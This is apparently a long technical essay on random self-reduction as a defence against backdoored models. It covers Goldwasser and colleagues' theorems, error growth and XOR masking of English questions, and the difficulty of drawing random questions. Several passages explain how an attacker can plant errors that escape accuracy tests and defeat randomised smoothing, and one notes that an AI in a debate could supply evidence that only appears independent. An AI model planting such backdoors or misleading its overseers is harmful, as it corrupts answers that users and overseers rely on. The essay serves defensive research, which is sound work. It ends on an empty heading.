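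The density in step 3 gives w the same distribution as v. Lines that leave x in slightly different directions spread apart, so the amount of the region around a short stretch of line grows as the (n − 1)th power of its distance from x. For a uniformly random point in a known direction from x, the distance therefore has density proportional to that power. Step 3 keeps the direction of v and draws a new distance from this distribution. Convexity matters because it makes the part of each line inside the region a single segment.

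Each query is therefore uniform on its own, whatever x is. As in the earlier reductions, several queries together can reveal x, but Goldwasser and colleagues treat the model as a fixed function, so its answer to one query can't depend on the others.

The full method repeats the procedure many times, discards the pairs in which v and w are too close together, and takes the median of the remaining estimates. If the model is badly wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs, at least two thirds of those estimates should be good, so the median should be good too. With 3,200 pairs, or 6,400 queries, the chance of failure at any given x is below one in 5,000. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the repair uses no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

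### How small errors grow

With exact arithmetic, the reduction would be as good as the ones in finite fields. Real predictions are approximate, though, and extending a line magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, the middle half of the values of r lie between about 0.986t and 0.997t, because nearly all the volume is far from x. Two points at the ends of that range are only 0.011t apart, but the line through them must be extended by about t to reach x. The formula therefore multiplies each answer by about 90. If the model's errors at the two points are 0.01 in opposite directions, the estimate at x is off by about 1.8.

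In general, the error in the repaired answer grows in proportion to n, the number of input numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the model's answers are within δ/(20n) of the true ones on all but 1 per cent of inputs, then the repaired answer is within δ of the linear rule at every x, except with a tiny probability. For a model with 1,000 input numbers and a tolerance of 100 dollars, the model's answers must be within half a cent of the true prices on 99 per cent of inputs. The true prices must also be within half a cent of some linear rule on 99 per cent of inputs, and real house prices are much further than that from any linear rule.

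The theorem also does not guarantee a correct answer at every x. The true answer may differ from the linear rule on a small fraction of inputs, and on those inputs the method returns the rule's value. If the house in question is one of these exceptions, the repaired prediction is wrong, but the attacker did not choose the error.

Reductions on finite groups avoid this growth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses one to multiply a long list of elements of a finite group, such as finding the net effect of a series of shuffles of five cards. The user inserts a random shuffle and its inverse between each pair of neighbouring steps, and adds one more random shuffle at each end. Because each random shuffle can be undone, the altered list is uniformly random whatever the original was. All the inserted shuffles cancel except the two at the ends, which the user knows and can reverse, so a correct answer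 to the altered list gives exactly the correct answer to the original.

On the bounded region, the attacker still has full control within the tolerance δ. This matters when a threshold turns the prediction into a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, because an attacker could push a borderline case either way. Random rounding reduces this power by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of, say, 10δ. The result may now be off by up to 11δ, but the attacker has at most about a 10 per cent chance of changing it.

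A second theorem does better if the noise in the true answers is benign, meaning that deviations from the linear rule are random, independent of the input and equally likely to be positive or negative. The defender now needs roughly √n log n labelled examples, far fewer than learning from scratch takes when n is large. These examples serve as the points v, so only the model's answer at w can introduce the attacker's errors. The defender also compares the model's answers with the true ones at other labelled points. When suitably weighted, these differences have exactly the same distribution as the errors to be removed, so subtracting them leaves estimates that scatter evenly on both sides of h(x).

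The defender then splits the estimates into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The more usual method, taking the median of the batch averages, fails here because up to a third of the estimates may be arbitrarily wrong. Most batches would then contain at least one bad value, which is enough to ruin the batch's average.

The result is correct on average at every x, so the attacker can no longer bias it in a chosen direction. The error also grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. But this guarantee applies only to extremely large n. With the proof's constants and the theorem's stated precision, the bound on the failure probability falls below 1 only when the defender has more than about 10¹⁷ labelled examples.

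### Polynomials and sums of parities

For a polynomial of degree d, the defender draws d + 1 points on a random line through x instead of two, choosing each distance by the same rule, and then interpolates as in a finite field. The number of queries depends on d but not on n, and the repair again needs no labelled examples. Learning such a polynomial from scratch, by contrast, takes a number of examples that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d.

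However, the proof requires the model's error on typical inputs to be smaller than the error allowed in the repaired answer by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. With n = 10 input numbers and degree d = 2, that factor is about 41 million.

A better algorithm couldn't avoid much of this, because some growth of the form n to a power proportional to d is unavoidable when the defender must recover the true value from the model's answers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two polynomials on the unit ball, one that is zero everywhere and another equal to (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre. At the centre they differ by 1. In 100 dimensions, 99.5 per cent of the ball lies so near the surface that 1 − |x|² is below 0.1, so for degree 8 the two polynomials differ by less than one ten-thousandth on nearly all inputs. A model that always returned zero would look accurate in both cases,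 and the defender could never tell from its answers which polynomial was the true one.

The third class of functions in the paper consists of functions of yes/no features, written as +1 and −1. An example is the majority vote of three features, which equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). Each term is a weight times a parity, which is a product of some of the features. Lists of +1s and −1s form a group under entry-by-entry multiplication, and the parity of a product of two lists is the product of their parities. The linear functions of zeros and ones discussed earlier are defined on essentially the same set of lists, but they rely on ordinary addition, which can produce lists outside the set. So whether a domain has enough structure depends on the function as well as on the set of questions.

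Every function of such features can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. Goldwasser and colleagues call the function Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has magnitude at least some threshold τ. In the majority example, τ is ½. To clean a suspect model, the defender first queries it using the standard Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weight of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples.

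The attacker can't influence the list if the model and the true answers are close enough on average, because each weight in the model is then within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the true function. A weight that should be zero stays below τ/3, and one that should be at least τ stays above 2τ/3, so a cut-off of τ/2 separates them. The new model therefore has almost exactly the same distribution for every accurate model the attacker might supply. This guarantee is stronger than the linear method's, and the procedure produces an entire clean model at once.

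It also requires a very accurate starting model. For the majority of three features, the model may err on at most one input in 576. The benefit is greatest for functions whose parities involve up to log₂ n features each. Researchers conjecture that nobody can learn even the simpler functions in this class from random examples in polynomial time, but cleaning an existing model takes only polynomial time. With 100 features, the existing model may err on at most about one input in 360,000.

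### Nearby queries and far ones

Randomised smoothing, a popular defence, also runs a model on random inputs and combines the answers, but it draws those inputs from close to x. It has worked well against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. If the model is right on most of the points around x, a majority vote gives the right answer. Smoothing assumes only that nearby inputs should normally get the same answer, so it needs no rule connecting distant inputs.

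A planted error can cover a whole region. Suppose the attacker corrupts the model at every point within distance 0.1 of x, in a 100-dimensional unit ball. The corrupted region takes up at most one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, so an accuracy test on random points has almost no chance of detecting it. If the smoothing procedure draws its points from within that distance, every answer is wrong and the vote is unanimous. An attacker can also defeat smoothing by tampering with the training data, even if the developer then trains the model honestly.

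The queries v and w are uniform over the whole ball, so each has at most a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of landing in the corrupted area. To spoil the answer at x, the attacker would have to corrupt enough of the region for a test of average accuracy to detect it. Asking a chatbot the same question in different words is like querying a point near x.

### What the defender has to know

The defender can test everything these theorems assume about the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples, where ε is the error rate the method tolerates. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that is on the order of 10,000 examples.

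The defence depends on an assumption about the true answers and the distribution of inputs. The attacker controls the model but not which houses exist or what they are worth, and the defender has to know in advance that the true answers lie close to a linear rule, a low-degree polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function. Tests for linear rules work under certain conditions. In general, Goldwasser and colleagues treat this closeness as a security assumption, and if it is false, the defence guarantees nothing.

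The defender must also know the input distribution, which is uniform in all these theorems. The resampling step would work with any distribution whose density the defender can calculate along a line. Past tax filings aren't enough, because no two of them are likely to lie on a straight line with the filing in question. The defender would have to invent new filings and know how typical each one was. The theorems therefore don't cover the tax example, with its addresses and yes-or-no verdicts.

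Removing planted errors with fewer resources than training a new model requires some knowledge of the input distribution. Suppose a method could do this for any accurate model, whatever the distribution. Given an honest model, the method would be learning from correct answers at inputs it chooses. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that, for methods that must work on every distribution, choosing the inputs can't reduce the resources needed by more than a constant factor. In his argument, the learner collects a large random sample of labelled examples and treats it as the entire distribution. It then runs the querying method on the sample and answers the queries from the sample itself. Because the sample is large enough, a rule that does well on it also does well on the full distribution.

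This argument doesn't apply to the method with v and w, because that method requires inputs spread evenly over a convex region, and a finite list of examples isn't spread that way. An earlier self-correcting procedure for polynomials over the real numbers works for any distribution, but only if the model is nearly right at every input, which means that it has no backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a proof that cleaning a model is no easier than learning from scratch if the true answers have no structure. Suppose there are 20 yes/no features, giving about a million possible inputs, and a coin toss decides the true answer for each. A defender who uses 1,000 labelled examples and 1,000 queries learns at most 2,000 answers and can only guess the rest. Someone without the model could do just as well by drawing 4,000 random labelled examples, which should include at least 2,000 different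 inputs. The answers at other inputs carry no information about the answer at x, so no recovery rule could exist, however well one randomised the queries.

### Later work on defences

Later research has mostly studied how much computation a defence needs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares defenders who publish a fixed model with defenders who do further work after they see the input, as the method with v and w does. The paper constructs a task in which each question can have many valid answers. On this task, under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who uses extra computation on each batch of questions can withstand attackers that defeat every fixed model built with the same training budget. Its defender may also flag inputs as suspicious, which the 2024 method never does.

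Their proof builds the task from encryption, so it doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave the same way. It supports the general idea that work done when a question is asked can protect against errors that no amount of care in training would prevent, but it doesn't use random self-reduction or provide a substitute for the recovery rule.

UK AISI's open problems include improving the 2024 paper's formal notion of defence and determining when defence against backdoors is possible. It also asks for a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. The result for Fourier-heavy functions is similar in spirit, but that question belongs to a different framework, in which the attacker chooses the input distribution and the input is drawn at random from it. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether broader families of ground-truth functions, of a type common in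 real data, have random self-reductions that would serve as a defence. They also suggest looking inside the model, since all their methods use only its answers.

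## English yes/no questions: combining one with a random other

Two lists of numbers have a sum, even if it sometimes falls outside the region where a model is accurate. English questions have no addition operation, so a reduction for them has to start with a way to combine the original question with a random one. Yes/no questions are the easiest to try because their answers form a group under addition modulo 2, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The sum is 1 when two answers differ and 0 when they agree, and adding the same answer a second time undoes the first addition.

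Suppose the original question is "Is this bridge safe?" and the random one is "Did it rain in Lagos yesterday?"

### Joining sentences end to end

The simplest way to combine the two questions is to write one after the other. Texts form a monoid under this operation, which means that grouping doesn't affect the result and adding the empty text changes nothing. In a group, applying the operation again with a suitable element can also undo any step. Joining texts can't be undone this way, because adding text to the end of "Is this bridge safe?" never makes it shorter.

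Recovering the answer would be easy, since the system would reply "yes, no" and the user would read the first word. But every query begins with the same 20-character question about the bridge, so a system that always misjudges this bridge will misjudge it in every query.

The lists of shuffles in *Ceiling of a Task* don't have this problem, because a shuffle with one random shuffle before it and another after it is still a single shuffle. English would work this way only if "bridge" with a random word before it and another after it amounted to one ordinary word, and if the answer to a question were the product of the values of its words.

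Mathematicians can add the missing inverses by giving each letter an anti-letter that cancels it. The result is a group, but it is infinite, so it has no uniform distribution. Most of its elements also contain anti-letters, so they aren't English.

### Numbering the questions

Numbering turns any finite set into a group. Suppose we number a million yes/no questions from 0 to 999,999 and add two questions by adding their numbers modulo a million. If the bridge question is number 350,000 and the random number r is 900,000, the query is question 250,000, which might be about the capital of Peru. The query is equally likely to be any of the million questions, whatever the original question was.

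This meets the first two requirements, but knowing the answer about Peru doesn't help answer the question about the bridge. The group operation has to be compatible with the answers, and with an arbitrary numbering it isn't.

If the answers were arbitrary, like the coin tosses in the sketch by Goldwasser and colleagues, a recovery rule chosen before the tosses could only guess the answer to the bridge question, unless one of the queries happened to be that question.

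A rule chosen afterwards could do better, but it would have to contain a large part of the table. For any set of 99,999 questions, the probability that at least one of ten uniform queries lands in the set is at most 0.99999, so for each question in the set, some random draw puts all ten queries outside it. Exact recovery would then determine all 99,999 answers from the answers outside the set. Any given reduction therefore works for at most one in 2⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹ of the possible tables, and for nearly all tables an exact reduction would take about 100,000 bits to write down, a tenth of the length of the table.

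Feigenbaum, Kannan and Nisan (1990) proved in *Lower bounds on random-self-reducibility* that random yes/no functions have no random self-reductions, even of quite general types. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

The answers to English questions aren't random, and one could choose the numbering to suit them. If the list includes every question and its negation, exactly half the answers are yes. The questions answered no can then get even numbers, and those answered yes can get odd numbers. An even number plus an odd number is odd, and two odd numbers make an even one, so the answers add correctly and the reduction is exact. However, to find the number of the bridge question, the user has to know whether that number is odd, which requires already knowing the answer.

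So it is easy to define a compatible group, but hard to find one in which the user can add questions without knowing their answers, the way anyone can add 30 and 45 without knowing 7 × 30.

### Asking whether exactly one claim is true

A user can combine two yes/no questions using only their wording, for example by asking "Is exactly one of these claims true: the bridge is safe; it rained in Lagos yesterday?" This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two questions. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, its answer is the sum modulo 2 of the two separate answers. If the combined answer and the answer about rain are both yes, then 1 + 1 = 0 and the bridge is unsafe.

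Recovery is exact for any two claims. *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) uses the term "group of questions" and notes that XOR is a group operation on propositions, with False as the identity.

The combined question still contains the whole question about the bridge, so the user has to simplify the combination until the original is hidden. This is possible for a small set of claims. Two claims, A ("the bridge is safe") and B ("it rained in Lagos yesterday"), allow four cases: both are false, only B is true, only A is true, or both are true. Writing the correct answer for each case in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives a four-digit truth table. "Is A true?" is 0011, "Is B true?" is 0101, and "Is exactly one of them true?" is 0110.

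There are 16 such tables, all of which *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) lists. The user draws one at random as a mask and adds it to A's table digit by digit, modulo 2. Six of the 16 masks give these queries:

| Mask | Mask in words | A plus the mask | Query in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | (always no) | 0011 | Is A true? |
| 0001 | Are both true? | 0010 | Is A true and B false? |
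| 0101 | Is B true? | 0110 | Is exactly one true? |
| 0110 | Is exactly one true? | 0101 | Is B true? |
| 1000 | Are both false? | 1011 | Is A true or B false, or both? |
| 1100 | Is A false? | 1111 | (always yes) |

In the fourth row, the masked question is only about rain. The user asks that question and the mask, then adds the two answers. Each of the 16 masks gives a different masked question, so each query is uniform over the 16 questions. Recovery is exact because the actual circumstance corresponds to the same position in every table, and adding two tables adds the digits in that position.

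This is a random self-reduction for a small set of English questions. If a system always gets "Is A true?" wrong and the other 15 questions right, the method fails for two of the 16 masks, and a majority vote over five runs fails about 1.6 per cent of the time.

Coding theorists call this construction the long code, which lists the right answer for every possible truth table. For k claims, its length is 2 to the power 2ᵏ (*Universal Factor Graphs*, 2012), which the lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describe as a "doubly-exponential blowup."

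Each added claim doubles the truth table, so the length of a single query also grows fast. With 20 claims, the table has 1,048,576 binary digits. Text made of letters and spaces carries less than five binary digits per character, so a typical question about 20 claims would take at least 220,000 characters however it is worded, about the length of a short novel. People don't ask questions this long or train systems on them.

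If the original question is one of the basic claims, a simpler version will do. The user picks a random subset of the 20 claims and asks whether an odd number of them are true. The user then asks the same question after adding the bridge claim to the subset, or removing it if it was already there. In each query, every subset is equally likely, and the XOR of the two answers is the answer about the bridge claim. These queries contain only about ten claims each, but they are hard to answer correctly. According to *The Mathematics of Questions*, combining two independent claims by XOR multiplies the sizes of their gaps, where a question's gap is the probability of yes minus the probability of no. A system that is 90 per cent sure of each claim has a gap of 0.8 on each, so its gap on a question about ten claims is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. It therefore answers that question correctly only about 55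 per cent of the time, while the guarantee for a two-query reduction requires more than 75 per cent.

Both versions have a second weakness. Suppose the system works out each combined answer from separate stored information about each claim, and the stored information wrongly lists the bridge as safe. The system then consistently answers half of the 16 questions about A and B incorrectly, and the reduction returns the wrong answer every time. The program that computed 8x instead of 7x had the same fault. Reductions correct errors on particular questions, but many errors that matter in English are false information about the world, which corrupts the answer to every question that depends on it.

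### Combined questions in practice

Researchers do join English questions with logical connectives, though for other purposes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test whether a model's probabilities for related questions fit together, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Their software takes questions from prediction markets and news articles and has a language model combine them. Random pairs were a problem because they produced what the paper calls "off-distribution" questions, such as one about SpaceX's value in 2030 on the condition that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40 per cent. So a language model scores 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the software keeps the top 200 for each type of check.

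That filter makes sense for their purpose, but it would ruin a reduction, because requiring the second question to be relevant to the bridge reveals that the user is interested in bridges. Always adding the same question about rain would be no better because, as *Average-Case Complexity* points out for reductions in general, a system could answer correctly on every string except those that a fixed reduction queries.

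Paleka and colleagues also tried to use logical relations to improve the answers. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model related questions and adjusts the model's forecasts until they no longer contradict each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

One of their checks comes close to a reduction that uses only everyday connectives. The probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" have the same sum as the probabilities of A and B. If the answers are certain and written as 1 or 0, the answers to "A or B", "A and B", and B therefore determine A exactly. But these questions don't hide A. Joining A to any of the 16 masks with "and" produces only four different truth tables, and in all of them the answer is no whenever A is false.

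The words for these operations are also ambiguous in everyday English. According to *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (2022), "A or B" literally includes the case where both are true, but readers typically exclude that case. The word "and" can also form a group, as in "Ann and Bob carried the piano", which may be true even if neither carried it alone. *FOLIO* (2022), a dataset of logic problems in English, reports that sentences negating an exclusive or were cumbersome to write, so it uses sentences in which someone does both things or neither.

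Language models have done poorly on some of these combinations. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, gave models multiple-choice questions with compound answers, such as "local events or empty parks" for where someone looking for company might go. Without examples or further training, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 82.5 out of 100 when the answers used "and", 70.1 with "or", and 39.6 with "neither/nor". Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.4 on "neither/nor", below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options. Wrong labels may explain some of the low "neither/nor" scores, since human checkers supported only 73.6 per cent of those labels. The study didn't include exclusive or.

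A much smaller Llama model scored 89 or higher on all three types after training on such questions. So a developer could include masked questions in the training distribution, which would answer the objection that nobody asks them. It wouldn't solve the problems of false information about the bridge or the length of the tables.

Even negation, the simplest mask, has led a language model to give inconsistent answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, now an old model, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

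People have trouble with exclusive or as well. Survey researchers use it in the crosswise model, which pairs a sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent was born in January or February. Respondents report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Because about one person in six was born in those months, the researcher can estimate how many people would answer yes to the sensitive question without knowing anyone's birthday. If the true figure is 10 per cent, about 77 per cent of respondents should report "the same". But if a fifth of them tick a box at random, about 71 per cent will, and the estimate rises to 18 per cent.

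Schnapp notes in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* that random answers are frequent in such surveys and bias estimates towards 50 per cent. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, ran five experiments in a general population survey, and the technique did not verifiably reduce the tendency to give socially acceptable answers in any of them. The arithmetic of exclusive or is exact, but the method depends on respondents answering the combined question as carefully as a plain one.

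### Adding vectors instead of sentences

Language models convert words and sentences into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Adding one vector to another can be undone by subtracting it. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word vectors sometimes follows meaning. For example, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is near the vector for "queen".

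Most points in the space of word vectors aren't the vector of any word, so a user who adds two word vectors has to round the result to the nearest word. After rounding, the user can't undo the addition. In a language with four words, at positions 0, 3, 4 and 8 on a line, adding the word at 4 to the word at 3 gives 7, which rounds to 8. Subtracting 4 then gives 4, not the original 3. Sentence vectors have the same problem, and two sentences with nearly the same vector, such as a claim and its negation, can have opposite answers.

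Adding two vectors also doesn't give the exclusive or of two answers. Suppose a system stores A and B as numbers and outputs yes when a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. With suitable weights and thresholds, it can compute "A and B" or "A or B". It can't compute exclusive or, because the scores for "only A" and "only B" would both have to be above the threshold and the scores for "both" and "neither" both below it, yet the two pairs of scores always have the same total.

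A system could still compute the exclusive or in a further step. The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses whether language models do this for unrelated features, though one commenter had trouble replicating the result in a somewhat different setting.

### Meaning built up from parts

Around 1970, the logician Richard Montague proposed treating grammar and meaning as two algebras connected by a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. The meaning of a compound sentence then depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the grammar joins them. The compatibility condition for a group, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), also makes f a homomorphism. So on Montague's account, English has the type of map that a reduction needs.

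The problem is the operations that this map preserves. *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* describes the standard treatment of "not", "and" and "or" as complement, intersection and union. Negating again undoes a negation, but "and" and "or" lose information. If it didn't rain in Lagos, then "the bridge is safe and it rained in Lagos" is false whether or not the bridge is safe.

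Montague's map goes from the parts to the whole. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) answers compound questions in the same direction. A language model judges each basic answer in isolation, and a separate optimisation program combines the judgements according to the connective. This helps when the parts are easier than the whole. A random self-reduction instead has to recover the answer to one part from the answers to random compound questions.

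For claims that are either true or false, one can build exclusive or from "and", "or" and "not", so this algebra already contains the group from the truth tables. Richer theories of questions may lack that group. *Interpolation in the Inquisitive Hierarchy* (2026) studies inquisitive logic, which covers questions as well as statements and interprets its formulas in Heyting algebras, where "A or not A" need not have the highest value. The smallest example has the values 0, ½ and 1. There, the operation that corresponds to "these two have the same answer" gives 0 when it combines 0 with either ½ or 1. The operation can't be undone, because knowing that one value and the result are both 0 doesn't determine whether the other value was ½ or 1.

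### Structure that nobody has found yet

The attempts above show only that a few natural ideas fail. English may have a suitable operation that nobody has thought of. Erata and colleagues point out that for over forty years experts had to derive every reduction by hand, and they describe the main difficulty as setting up a search space that contains the right queries and relations.

However, one limit applies to every operation, including undiscovered ones. The user doesn't know the facts in advance, so the recovery rule has to work in every circumstance. If the bridge's safety were different, along with whatever follows from it, the right answer to the original question would change. For every random draw, the right answer to at least one of the k queries would then have to change too. If each query is a typical question, the answers to at least 1/k of all typical questions must therefore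 depend on this bridge, which is at least a tenth of them when there are ten queries.

Loosening the requirements doesn't help much. If a query can be up to ten times as likely as under the usual distribution, the required share falls to one in a hundred, and if the rule may also fail a third of the time, it falls to one in 300. Random truth tables meet this condition easily, because changing A changes the answer to half of them. The questions people actually ask clearly don't, since hardly any of them have anything to do with a particular bridge.

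The argument doesn't apply to questions whose answers couldn't have been different, such as whether a certain large number is prime, because there is no second circumstance to compare. It also assumes that the bridge's safety could change without many other facts changing. A reduction could in principle exploit regularities of the actual world that link seemingly unrelated facts, but its user would need some reason to trust those regularities in the case at hand.

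Several areas of computing have threshold theorems, which show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one. UK AISI lists as a related open problem whether similar theorems are possible "for the natural language context". The debate protocol that prompted the question gets its stability from several independent pieces of evidence for one claim. All of that evidence would be about the bridge, so it wouldn't have to look like typical questions. But in the same agenda, the institute also lists as open how to tell when pieces of evidence are really independent, and warns that an AI system could supply many that only appear to be.

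## Drawing an English question at random

In the combined question about the bridge, "Did it rain in Lagos yesterday?" stood in for a random question, but nobody drew it at random. It is obvious how to draw a number from 0 to 100 at random, but there are several possible ways to draw an English question, and they produce very different questions.

### Random strings and random sentences

The simplest method is to fix a length and pick each character at random. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, use an alphabet of 93 letters, digits, punctuation marks and common symbols, including the space. With that alphabet, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹⁶ strings of 100 characters.

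To estimate how many of these are English, one can measure how predictable English is. Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text, and estimated that each character carries roughly one bit of information once the guesser has seen the previous hundred. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models, whose results after a hundred characters lie within Shannon's bounds. Early characters are harder to guess, so suppose a 100-character question carries 200 bits in total. Then about 2²⁰⁰ strings account for nearly all the English of that length, or one in every 4 × 10¹³⁶ strings.

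The user could still include gibberish in the domain and define the correct answer to it as "That is not a question". But a system that gave this reply to every input would score almost perfectly on average while getting every real question wrong.

A formal grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, excludes the gibberish. Suppose a grammar produces questions such as "Is the bridge safe?" and "Is the bridge near the river old?", using three nouns (bridge, river, treaty), two adjectives (safe, old) and at most three nouns in a chain. There are 6 questions with one noun, 18 with two and 54 with three, 78 in all. A program that tossed a coin after each noun to decide whether to add another would produce one-noun questions half the time, although they make up only 6 of the 78. To draw uniformly, the program has to base its probabilities on counts of the questions. It continues after the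 first noun with probability 72/78, because 72 of the 78 questions have more than one noun, and after the second with probability 54/72, because 54 of those 72 have a third.

This counting also works for large grammars, because a computer can calculate the number of long sentences from the numbers of shorter pieces. The rules must build each sentence in only one way. "Did Ann see the man with the telescope?" has two structures, so a program that counted structures would draw it twice as often as it should.

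The questions it draws are grammatical but usually make no sense. "Is the treaty near the bridge near the river safe?" is as likely as any other. Short questions are also rare, because there are far more long ones. With 10,000 nouns instead of three, only about one question in 10,000 would be shorter than the maximum length, and a one-noun question would come up about once in a hundred million draws.

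### Questions from people and from models

Drawing from a fixed dataset avoids nonsense, since someone wrote each question for a reason. If the dataset comes with an answer key, though, a user whose question is in it can look up the answer. A log of questions people have asked a chatbot has no key, but human checkers can estimate the system's error rate on it. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the checkers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

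However, the original question and all the queries would have to be in the log. People constantly ask questions that nobody has asked in those words before, and a reduction that builds its queries from a new question would almost never produce one already in the log.

A language model can generate new questions indefinitely. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that averages four or five characters, and it writes a question by choosing tokens according to these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of a question's tokens gives the probability that the model would produce it. This probability depends on the model. Scheibner and colleagues compared four models and found that three agreed almost perfectly on how predictable English is after more than 1,000 characters of context. With fewer than 100 characters, the models disagreed much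 more, and many questions are shorter than that.

A person could also choose the question. Paul Christiano has described how he would do this if someone asked him for a random one. He would first choose a strategy at random, leaving out any that were actively malicious. He might type a uniformly random string 5 per cent of the time, ask about something that had happened to him 2 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent of the time divide all possible questions into a hierarchy and flip a coin at each branch. He would also often think of one random question and then ask another that came up while he was answering it.

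This comes closer than the other methods to what people mean by a random question. But nobody, including Christiano, could calculate the probability that he would ask about a particular bridge. He uses the idea to define a question's complexity, and says his definition is surely not the right one.

### Questions with no definite answer

Many of the questions these methods produce have no correct answer. "Is the treaty near the bridge safe?" assumes there is a treaty near the bridge. The questions people ask themselves often depend on context. The answer to "Is this bridge safe?" depends on which bridge the speaker means and what is about to cross it, and a chatbot log will contain requests such as "Can you make it shorter?". Other questions are about taste. The definition of a random self-reduction assumes a function f that gives every question in the domain a correct answer, and without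 such a function the system's error rate is undefined.

One could add a third answer, "no definite answer". This defines f for every question, but it can prevent the user from recovering the answer about the bridge. If the question about Lagos has no definite answer, then "Is exactly one of these claims true?" has none either, whether or not the bridge is safe, and the user would have to draw another question.

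Suppose that a third of all draws have no definite answer and a reduction needs three independent draws that do. All three have answers in 8 attempts out of 27, so the user needs about 3.4 attempts on average. Redrawing also raises the probability of drawing each remaining question by a factor of at most 3.4. The queries no longer follow the original distribution exactly, but a reduction can tolerate some departure from it.

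### How far the queries may depart from the distribution

If a system has a measured error rate of ε on a distribution μ of questions, the questions it gets wrong have a total probability of ε under μ. So if no question is more than C times as likely to come up as a query as it is under μ, the system gets each query wrong with probability at most Cε.

Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and C is 50. Each query then gets a wrong answer with probability at most 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one wrong answer in three queries is at most 15 per cent. A majority vote over eleven independent runs would fail at most about once in 380. With C at 1,000, the bound for a single query is 100 per cent, so the system could get every query wrong. Voting already loses its guarantee when C reaches 167, because the bound for three queries then exceeds one half.

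The survey *Average-Case Complexity* calls this condition domination. It lets the factor C grow polynomially with the length of the question, because it deals with algorithms that a user can make more accurate by running them for longer. To keep the final failure rate below δ, the user runs the algorithm at a failure rate of δ/C. An AI system offers no comparable way to choose ε. The survey's definition also averages over the original questions, whereas a random self-reduction has to keep C small for every original question, however strange.

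Christiano measures the complexity of a set of queries by the logarithm of C, which he explains as the number of bits of selection needed to turn samples from μ into samples of the queries. A C of 50 is about 5.6 bits. He also suggests a more forgiving version that ignores a small share of the queries. If 2 per cent of the queries could be anything and the rest satisfied the condition with C at 50, each query would hit an error at most 7 per cent of the time, and three queries at most 21 per cent.

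### Why C is hard to bound for text

It is often easy to show that C is large. If every query mentions a bridge and only one question in 10,000 under μ does, then some query must be at least 10,000 times as likely as it is under μ. The same argument applies if every query contains a stock phrase such as "Is exactly one of these claims true". If C is 10,000 and there are three queries, a vote has a guarantee only if ε is below one in 60,000. To confirm an error rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, human checkers would have to check about 180,000 answers and find no mistakes.

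Showing that C is small is much harder. When a reduction works on a known region, as in the method that queries two points on a line with x, the user can calculate the probability of each query. Nobody can do this for text under the training distribution, which results from collecting web pages, filtering them and adding further rounds of training. Counting occurrences doesn't work either, because a question that carries 200 bits has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ and will almost certainly not appear in any collection of text, even if it is typical. Comparing features of the two sets of questions can reveal a large C, but finding no difference doesn't show that C is small, because the comparison may have missed the feature that matters.

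A language model's probabilities could replace the true ones, but they would have to be extremely accurate. Over a 100-character question, an error of 0.1 bits per character adds up to 10 bits, which puts the probability off by a factor of 1,024. To estimate the probability within a factor of 50, the model has to be accurate to about 0.056 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues' four models differed most at these short lengths. Poems were also much less predictable than web pages for one of their models, so an estimate that is accurate for one kind of text may not be accurate for another.

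Breaking a question into parts can reduce C. Christiano's example of a part is "When did this happen?", which someone could ask about an event while working out whether it helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Because many questions lead to this part, it is more typical than any one of them. He calculates that if each question has 16 parts, a part has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original to count as simpler. But the part still names the event, and people have to work out the original answer by reasoning, without an exact rule. Christiano accepts that this would lose some abilities. For example, a group of translators would translate a sentence worse if none of them saw all of it.

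### The universal distribution

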